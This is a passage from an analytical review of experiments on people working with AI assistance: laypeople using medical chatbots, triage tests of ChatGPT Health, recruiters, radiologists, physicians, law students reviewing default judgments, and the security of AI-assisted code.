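Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They began with MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for human candidates.

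These scores were higher than users' success rates in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for conditions, and in 26 of the 30 for care. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The team describes the benchmark scores and the human results as largely uncorrelated. Only six of the questions were about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, so the scores on those topics were probably very noisy, and noise weakens any correlation.

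The team then tried simulated users, which are language models prompted to play a person. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%. The control group named a relevant condition in roughly 47% of cases, so a developer relying on the simulation would have expected chatbots to help people identify conditions. In fact, real people who used the chatbots identified relevant conditions less often than the control group.

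A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios real users would find hardest. To test this, the team regressed the human success rates on the simulated ones. A coefficient of 1 would mean that when simulated users did ten points better in one scenario than in another, real users did ten points better too, while a coefficient of 0 would mean that the simulated rates did not help predict the human ones.

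| Model | Coefficient for level of care | Coefficient for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation helped somewhat to predict choices of care, at least with GPT-4o. A coefficient of 0.33 means that real people succeeded about 33 percentage points more often in a scenario that simulated users always got right than in one they always got wrong. The simulation showed no relationship with real people's success at identifying conditions. Each coefficient is based on only ten scenarios, so the intervals are wide and a modest relationship remains possible, but none extends above 0.62.

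Simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care, whereas real users of the same model made different choices.

### What the experiment leaves open

The participants read about symptoms instead of having them. They received £2.25 each and had nothing to lose if they were wrong. Ethan Goh, who leads the AI Research and Science Evaluation Network at Stanford University, said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health.

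The control group worked under the same conditions, so these limits undermine the finding of a reversal only if they held back chatbot users more, which is possible. A person with a real stomach ache can answer a chatbot's follow-up questions, but a participant could answer only those the scenario covered. The scenarios also described common conditions, many of which people may already have known something about. A chatbot might help more with a rare disease.

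The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and an OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that the company's current models are significantly better at answering health questions than the one in the experiment, which it has since phased out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. A model that asks better questions and gives one clear recommendation could recover many of the lost answers, but there is little to gain from better diagnosis of complete written cases alone, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of them.

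### Other trials, including some with benefits

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the researchers entered symptoms into ChatGPT and Ada, a symptom-checking app, beforehand. Participants saw only the results, so they could not leave out information by typing too little. The team recruited 600 people in Germany in March 2024 and gave each of them a description of symptoms that a real patient had written. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then read advice from one of the two tools and chose again.

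Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT brought no benefit (54.8% before, 54.2% after). The baseline was people's unaided judgement, which should be easier to improve on than their judgement with a search engine. These two baselines may differ little, though, since *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites a study in which searching the internet changed few people's decisions about diagnosis or care.

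People's overall accuracy didn't change after they read ChatGPT's advice, but their decisions became more cautious. Among cases where self-care was enough, correct decisions fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Among emergencies, they rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, although there were too few of these cases to rule out chance. An unnecessary appointment does much less harm than a missed emergency, so this shift could be a net benefit to patients. It could also send more people to services that are already overcrowded.

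A complete description of the symptoms was therefore not enough to make ChatGPT useful on average. The model also has to be substantially better than the person it is advising, because even a modest loss of information can eliminate a small advantage. When the task is choosing the right level of care, the advantage is often small. A review of 19 studies by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that language models chose correctly in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. In the Oxford experiment, the models scored 56.3% and the people 43%.

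Two large trials in China, both published in January 2026, had more encouraging results, although neither measured whether people could diagnose themselves. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 real patients and relatives at two hospitals. Before the appointment, a chatbot called PreA spent about three and a half minutes asking about the patient's history, then sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations took an average of 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own, against 4.41 minutes for those who didn't. Patients who used PreA also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 against 3.44.

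The doctors rated PreA's reports far more useful than the ones they received for other patients, but those contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings. And a shorter consultation is a benefit to a crowded hospital without necessarily being one to the patient. Still, the design avoids both of the losses in the Oxford experiment. PreA asks for the missing information, and a specialist decides which of its suggestions to take seriously. (Trials in which doctors themselves consult a model have had mixed results, which the next section covers.)

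The other trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave a chatbot to 2,113 people from 11 provinces. Half of them first received a short online course on how to talk to it, with videos of up to 30 seconds on topics such as how to start a conversation. Evaluators then read the chats and rated how well each person understood their own health needs. Those who had taken the course averaged 2.95, against 2.34 for those who hadn't. The gain was twice as large for people aged 40 or over as for younger people.

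Everyone in this trial used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using it was better or worse than going without. The results suggest that some of the communication problems have a simple remedy, but not whether that remedy leads to better decisions, because the ratings were based on the conversations themselves.

Although these trials appeared in 2026, both chatbots ran on small OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation. None of the trials described here compares members of the public using a 2026 model with similar people using a search engine. The Oxford reversal is good evidence about chatbots from 2024, but whether it would happen again with current ones is unknown.

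### Whether people can recognize a bad answer

The Oxford participants discarded correct suggestions, but people may also accept incorrect ones. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the team classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. Across three experiments, about 300 laypeople read a mixture of these answers and the doctors' own.

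In one experiment, participants had to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. In another, they didn't know the source and rated the answers themselves:

| Answer | Participants who considered it valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Tendency to follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
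| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People were about as willing to follow advice from a low-accuracy answer as from a high-accuracy answer or a doctor's, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

However, a "low accuracy" reply was not necessarily wrong, since it could get that label if most of the four physicians answered "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. Those physicians also knew that an AI had written the replies. When Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. So some of the low-accuracy answers may have been better than the label suggests. GPT-3 is now long out of date. Some of the doctors on HealthTap also wrote in hurried fragments, which probably made the AI look better.

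The title says that people overtrust AI, but the second experiment can't show this because participants didn't know they were judging an AI's answers. It does show that people have trouble telling a reliable medical answer from a doubtful one. That could lead to overreliance if people acted on the answers, but nobody in the experiment did. This difficulty also fits the Oxford results, since people who can't judge a suggestion may be as likely to reject a good one as to accept a bad one.

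The same difficulty may arise with newer chatbots. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions a patient might ask. The physicians saw clear differences and judged ChatGPT the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. They also tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, are far too few to support a general conclusion. But if the finding holds up, users can't easily tell which model's replies need more checking, and the theoretical models in the previous section show how harmful such misjudgements can be.

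### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' medical questions, in January 2026. That month Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently a person needs care (triage) and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the team varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care to produce 960 responses.

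ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) or impending respiratory failure to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When a borderline case mentioned friends or family playing down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation were 11.7 times as high, and the change was usually toward less urgent care.

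Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera replied in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (March 2026) that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. The prompts required the chatbot to choose one of four lettered options, use only the information in the message and answer even if it would normally have asked a question first.

They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 cases of their own, using both exam-style prompts and messages like those patients might send. The patient-style messages raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%, which they report as a 6.4-point improvement. Changing only the answer format had a much larger effect in one asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Both Claude models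 were right every time in either format.

This is good evidence that the answer format can create apparent failures, but weaker evidence that it caused those of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test because it wasn't available in their region. They tried the original prompts for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases on two other models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 attempts, even though it had to choose a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 attempts for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. When they removed the exam-style instructions from those prompts, some models improved and others got worse. The reply's title, which attributes the failures to the format and not the models, goes further than these results support. Even at the improved accuracy of 70.1%, about three cases in ten received the wrong advice.

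The cases also have problems. Language models wrote both the scenarios and the messages meant to sound like patients, with a clinician directing and reviewing the work. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the free-text answers, including their own.

Neither team observed patients using a chatbot, so their disagreement is about how to design a model-level test. Their results can't show how often ChatGPT Health's users go to the wrong place for care, or whether people's use of it reverses the test findings in either direction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think their own results probably understate what models can do in practice, because a real conversation lets models clear up ambiguities. But the Oxford participants could exchange as many messages as they liked, and the models still mentioned relevant conditions much less often than when they had the full text. Newer models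 may handle conversations better, but that has to be tested with real people.

The reply also matters for interpreting the Oxford experiment, where the models also had to choose from a fixed list of five levels of care. If this format lowered the models' score of 56.3%, they were better at judging urgency than the score suggests, and their users fell further short of them. The finding that using the models didn't help participants would still hold, because all the participants chose from the same list.

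## Experiments with professionals: doctors, radiologists and recruiters

Laypeople struggle to tell a good medical answer from a bad one, but professionals should find this easier in their own field. Their employers can also pay them for accuracy and tell them how reliable the AI is. Dell'Acqua did both in the most direct test of a ranking reversal, an experiment on his theory that a better AI makes people less careful.

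### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an OECD test of adult skills, so he could check every decision against a real score. The recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn up to $20 more for accuracy.

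He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that gave the right recommendation 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The 75% and 85% AIs came from algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, while the 100% AI displayed the true answer. He told the recruiters roughly how accurate their AI was. After each of the first 12 applications, eight of which they reviewed with the AI's help, they found out whether they had been right. The main results cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

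| AI | Recruiter is right | Score including confidence (1 to 10) | Recruiter agrees with the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | | 20.2 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% | 30.2 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% | 18.8 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made slightly better decisions about whom to interview than those with the 85% AI, but the gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also asked recruiters how confident they were in each decision, and combined the decision and the confidence rating into a score from 1 (extremely confident and wrong) to 10 (extremely confident and right). Recruiters with the 75% AI scored 0.21 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). So there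 is weak evidence of a ranking reversal when confidence is counted, and no real evidence of one in the interview decisions alone.

The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they opened about the same number of sections of each application, so it isn't clear what they did with the extra time. Recruiters with no AI spent about as long as those with the 85% AI, although in Dell'Acqua's model people work hardest when they have no useful AI. This suggests that the 75% AI made recruiters think more, rather than that the 85% AI made them pay less attention.

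Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the 75% AI mainly to experienced recruiters. It raised their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI (10.9 points versus 16.8), apparently because they were more willing to overrule it. These differences are too imprecise to rely on, since each estimate has a standard error of roughly two to three points. Recruiters with the weaker AI had an advantage over recruiters without AI of 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, although Dell'Acqua writes in his abstract that they learned to work with it better.

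### Whether the recruiters should have been there at all

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues from the same figures that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. With recruiters making the final decision, the AI that was 85% accurate on its own produced correct answers 74.4% of the time.

The AI alone didn't always beat the recruiters using it, since the 75% AI and its users tied. Judging by the agreement rates, recruiters who overruled the 75% AI must have been right about half the time, so their changes cancelled out. When they overruled the 85% AI, they were right only about 30% of the time. Following the 85% AI when it was wrong was therefore only part of their problem, and they would have done better by following it every time.

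Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the differences between groups. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". If the wording made people complacent, an employer could fix the problem by describing the AI more cautiously. Practice would hardly have helped recruiters judge the AI's accuracy for themselves, because over eight applications the weaker AI would be right six times on average and the better one about seven. Collins suspects that the accuracy result wouldn't replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

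Every group of recruiters with AI scored at least as well as the group without it, so there was no baseline reversal. The 85% AI produced a shortfall and a no-benefit result, the latter because its users' two-point lead over unaided recruiters could be chance. The experiment nonetheless has a reputation for showing a baseline reversal. Collins quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* in which recruiters with high-quality AI make worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

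A later experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same drop in effort without the reversal. They paid laypeople to judge whether statements were true, aided by probability estimates from GPT-4o. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgement only slightly worse. More precise information from the AI still raised their accuracy overall.

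### Updates that move the mistakes

A more accurate model can also lead to worse results if it makes mistakes on different kinds of cases from the old one. Suppose a clerk uses an AI to read 100 invoices. The old version misreads 20, all handwritten, and the clerk has learned to check every handwritten invoice, so no mistakes get through. The new version misreads 10, but all are printed. The clerk still checks only the handwritten invoices, so all 10 mistakes get through.

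Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, ran an experiment in which workers first learned from experience when an AI tended to fail. The researchers then updated the AI. They call an update compatible if it doesn't introduce errors in cases that the old version got right. Compatible updates improved the performance of worker and AI together, but incompatible ones reduced it even though the AI had become more accurate.

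This is a ranking reversal between two versions of one system. The comparison group was workers whose AI did not change. Unlike the reversal in Dell'Acqua's model, this one doesn't depend on workers saving effort, because they had good reason to trust the AI where they did. The reversal may fade, since performance settled again once users had adjusted to the update.

Bansal and colleagues found that workers understood an AI's failures more easily when a few simple conditions described them and the AI failed consistently. Chatbots often fail less predictably than that, so their users may know less about when they fail, and an update may disrupt them less. The risk of disruption is greater for a specialist who has used one tool on similar cases for years. Developers can reduce this risk by penalizing new errors when they retrain a model, though Bansal and colleagues found that this can reduce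 accuracy. Retraining on more data does not solve the problem by itself. In their simulations, it made classifiers more accurate, but compatibility with the old version was sometimes surprisingly low.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, that when radiologists saw an AI's estimates for chest X-rays, their assessments moved towards the estimates but became no more accurate on average. The AI was a classification algorithm, not a language model. On its own, it outperformed about three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists, Moehring said in an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*.

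This is a no-benefit result compared with radiologists reading X-rays without AI, and evidently also a shortfall. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident, particularly that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The average therefore combines a baseline reversal in the uncertain cases with an offsetting benefit in the others.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated those estimates as independent of their own assessments, although both came from the same X-ray.

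An invented example shows how much damage the second mistake can do. Suppose 10% of the patients in a clinic have pneumonia. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also reports 30%, based on the same shadow. This adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But a finding that raises the chance from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9, and a radiologist who counts it twice multiplies them by 3.9 again, reaches 62%, and wrongly concludes that the patient probably has pneumonia. Double counting does less harm when the AI is confident and reliable, because it pushes the radiologist further towards an answer that is usually right.

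The radiologists did improve when they were given contextual information about the patient, which the AI didn't have. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The August 2026 version of the paper keeps the main findings, but the experiment is several years old and its results may not apply to radiologists who now use AI every day.

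### Doctors using language models

Doctors who consulted GPT-4 in a late 2023 experiment gained little from it, even though the model scored much higher than they did. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, so the control group was a realistic baseline. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

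The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial found no clear benefit from using GPT-4, though a modest benefit or a small harm remains possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, higher than the median for participants who used it.

The shortfall may be smaller than 16 points. The model's score comes from only three attempts at the six cases, and the interval around its lead over the control group runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the full text of each case with a prompt they had refined beforehand, whereas many of the physicians had little experience with chatbots. The scoring also gave credit for written reasoning, which is easier for a model to produce than for a doctor with about ten minutes per case.

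Other trials have found benefits. In one summarized in NEJM Clinician, 92 physicians decided how to manage five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with only conventional resources. They also took longer, according to the review of earlier research in *AI Consilium* (2026). In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in the same review, doctors consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. These later results make it hard to generalize the 2023 finding of no benefit to doctors and language models as a whole.

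Pathologists also benefited from AI in a crossover trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). With the AI's help, they corrected a mistaken diagnosis in 9.1% of 5,264 readings and became less accurate in 0.6%. The AI was wrong in only 2.3% of those readings, so the low rate of harm may reflect its accuracy more than the pathologists' ability to catch its mistakes.

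### What happens when the advice is wrong

Doctors can rely seriously too much on an AI even when it improves their average accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This was a clear improvement, but slightly below the accuracy of the AI alone, which was right on roughly 87% of the questions that three physicians had reviewed. The study's baseline was only the physicians' unaided judgement.

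In cases where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. The physicians in the second group had looked at the AI's evidence and found it convincing, so they weren't following it blindly. But the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly vary the quality of the citations, so some physicians may have judged a citation to be supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

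Qazi and colleagues tested overreliance more directly in 2025 by planting errors in a model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had each completed 20 hours of training in how to use and evaluate AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

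Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, against 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

The result is easy to misread because everyone in the trial, including the comparison group, had AI. The trial also didn't compare two models with different test scores, or compare people's performance with that of an AI working alone, so it shows none of the four results. Nor can it distinguish doctors who were misled by bad advice from doctors who only missed out on good advice. A doctor who rightly ignored a wrong recommendation would still be at a disadvantage against a colleague who was shown the right answer.

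Planting errors in half the cases is a reasonable way to study how people react to mistakes, but it doesn't show how much harm a model does in practice. The same applies to a study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarizes. They found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't remove the effect. A system that biased ought to fail its own test, so the harm would confirm the test result rather than reverse it.

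Some evidence suggests that warnings help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light, based on the judgements of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped. The ratings seem more likely to have helped, because a doctor can't use a single accuracy figure to decide which of six recommendations to doubt.

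### Court reviewers who did better with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination generally still did better than people without AI, so the result is usually a shortfall rather than a reversal. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combining the two also tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

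A more recent experiment with a decision task had a better outcome. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied lawsuits in which a company that has bought old debts sues a person who never responds. The court can then rule for the company by default, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case for this check. The team audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

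The researchers trained 66 law students to review these cases and randomly assigned them to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the supporting passage from the case file. Students could open the original page to check. The control group had the same files and checklist, and both groups had up to ten minutes per case.

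| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
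| Court request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Overall, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the control group and about a quarter faster. The control group was a fairly strong baseline because it had a clear checklist and more time than court staff get. The students with AI also scored higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but by no more than three points on each, and the advantage wasn't statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that students with AI did no worse than the AI alone, not that they improved on it.

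The students still accepted some incorrect recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. The experiment is less informative about serious defects because there were few to find. Each group caught half of the six cases with a flawed record of ownership. Law students new to the task may also respond to an assistant differently from attorneys who have reviewed hundreds of cases.

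### Why some pairs work and others don't

How easily people could check the AI's output probably explains much of the contrast between the law students and the recruiters. Finding the date of a last payment in about 55 pages of documents takes time, but confirming it takes seconds once the AI has pointed to the right line. The students' largest gains in accuracy came on requirements of this kind. A recruiter can't use a CV to confirm an AI's estimate of someone's mathematical ability, and can only weigh it against another uncertain guess. Citations also helped Chanda's physicians when they led to a correct answer, but a medical source leaves more room for interpretation than a quoted payment date and can seem to support a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient.

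People can also contribute if they know something that the AI doesn't. Radiologists can often see a patient's history as well as the X-ray. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the applications and the algorithms drew on the same survey, so recruiters had little chance to add anything. People can contribute even if they are worse than the AI overall. The law students were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement but didn't make its results worse. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students and the assistant made different mistakes, so each could correct the other.

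The effect of feedback is less clear. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' study needed it to learn where their AI failed, but an update to the AI could make what they had learned misleading. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study received feedback on a dozen decisions and were still poor at judging when to overrule the better AI. Radiologists in ordinary practice may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

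As models improve, people may have less to add in tasks where they can't easily check the answer or contribute their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen in their fact-checking task if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some uncertain statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They based this estimate on how people had behaved with GPT-4o, assuming that people would respond in the same way to the same stated probability from GPT-5.6 Sol.

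## Experiments and field data: the security of AI-assisted code

A programmer can run a program and see within seconds whether it works, but an insecure program usually behaves just like a secure one until somebody attacks it. Someone who accepts an AI's code because it runs has therefore learned almost nothing about its security. Several experiments have tested whether people who use AI coding assistants write less secure software than people who don't.

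### How a code security test works

One of the best-known security flaws these tests look for is SQL injection. Suppose a school's website asks for a new pupil's name and adds it to a database. A careless program builds the database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. This works for ordinary names, but an attacker can type a name, then punctuation that ends the command, then a second command that deletes every record, and the database carries out both. A secure program sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats everything in the name box as a name.

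Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested whether GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, would make mistakes like this. They used a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, published by the non-profit MITRE. For each weakness that suited the test, they wrote short unfinished programs that someone could easily complete in an insecure way. Copilot suggested up to 25 completions for each program. The team discarded those that wouldn't compile and checked the rest for the weakness with a scanning tool or by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 programs, which covered 89 scenarios, were vulnerable.

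The 40% figure may overstate how often Copilot's everyday code was insecure, because the scenarios invited a particular mistake. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports that another team found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to a standard set of programming problems unrelated to security. But the 40% could also be too low, since the test checked for only one weakness per scenario and a program that passed might contain others. The test also didn't check whether the code did its job, so a program that didn't work could count as secure.

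The figure also doesn't show how often people would make the same mistakes. Asare and colleagues tried to find out by giving Copilot prompts based on real programs in which a human had introduced a vulnerability. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Copilot repeated the human's mistake in about 33% of cases. This result can't show that Copilot writes safer code than people do, because the study deliberately used only cases in which a human had failed. A fair comparison needs people and an assistant to attempt the same new tasks.

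### The experiment that found harm

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant and 14 without one. About 85% were students and the rest professionals. The assistant was OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, a code-writing model from the same family as the one behind early Copilot. Participants who had it typed requests in a separate window and could copy the results into their program. Both groups could search the web, which made the control group a realistic baseline. Participants had two hours for six tasks, one of which the researchers later dropped because its wording was too vague.

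The table gives the share of participants whose answers had no security mistakes. An answer could count as secure even if it did not work, so the last two columns show the share whose answers were both secure and fully correct.

| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI | Secure and correct, with AI | Secure and correct, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
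| Sign a message so that others can verify it (Python) | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

The control group did better on four of the five tasks, but it had only 14 people, so each person counts for about seven percentage points. The result for signing a message, for example, compares three of those 14 with one of the 33 people in the other group.

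Perry and colleagues write in their abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". Some of the unadjusted comparisons support this. For example, people with the assistant were more likely to write insecure encryption, and some used ciphers that are trivial to break. But after the researchers adjusted for participants' security training, experience and student status, none of the five differences met their threshold for significance. Across the pooled tasks, the odds of a secure answer with the assistant were about half those without it, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 0.28 to 1.02. The assistant probably made the code less secure, but the difference could be due to chance.

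Another problem with the database task is that the paper's figures conflict. The text reports that 36% of people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, against 7% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. But the results table classes 21% of the control group's answers as insecure, and SQL injection was the only flaw that counted as insecure. If the table is right, the difference could easily be due to chance.

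The assistant could mislead people. In the signing task, it gave one participant a program that failed to run because a line was missing. The participant worked out from the error messages which library to add, wrote some tests, saw the program pass them and submitted code that was correct but insecure. Perry and colleagues found that the assistant often suggested libraries that were labelled unsafe in their own documentation. Some people in the control group learned the secure way to handle file paths by searching the web, and people with an assistant may have searched less often.

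### Confidence, trust and the wording of prompts

On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Among people who had written insecure encryption, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. A company that relies on programmers to say when their code needs a security review would therefore get fewer warnings from those using the assistant, whose code probably needs more review.

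Among participants with the assistant, those who trusted it less wrote more secure code. On the folder task, the average trust rating was 1.5 for those with secure answers and 4.0 for those with insecure ones. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53, but only one person with the assistant gave a secure answer. Participants rated their trust after finishing, so catching a mistake might have led someone both to fix it and to trust the assistant less. The correlation therefore can't show that making people more suspicious would improve their code.

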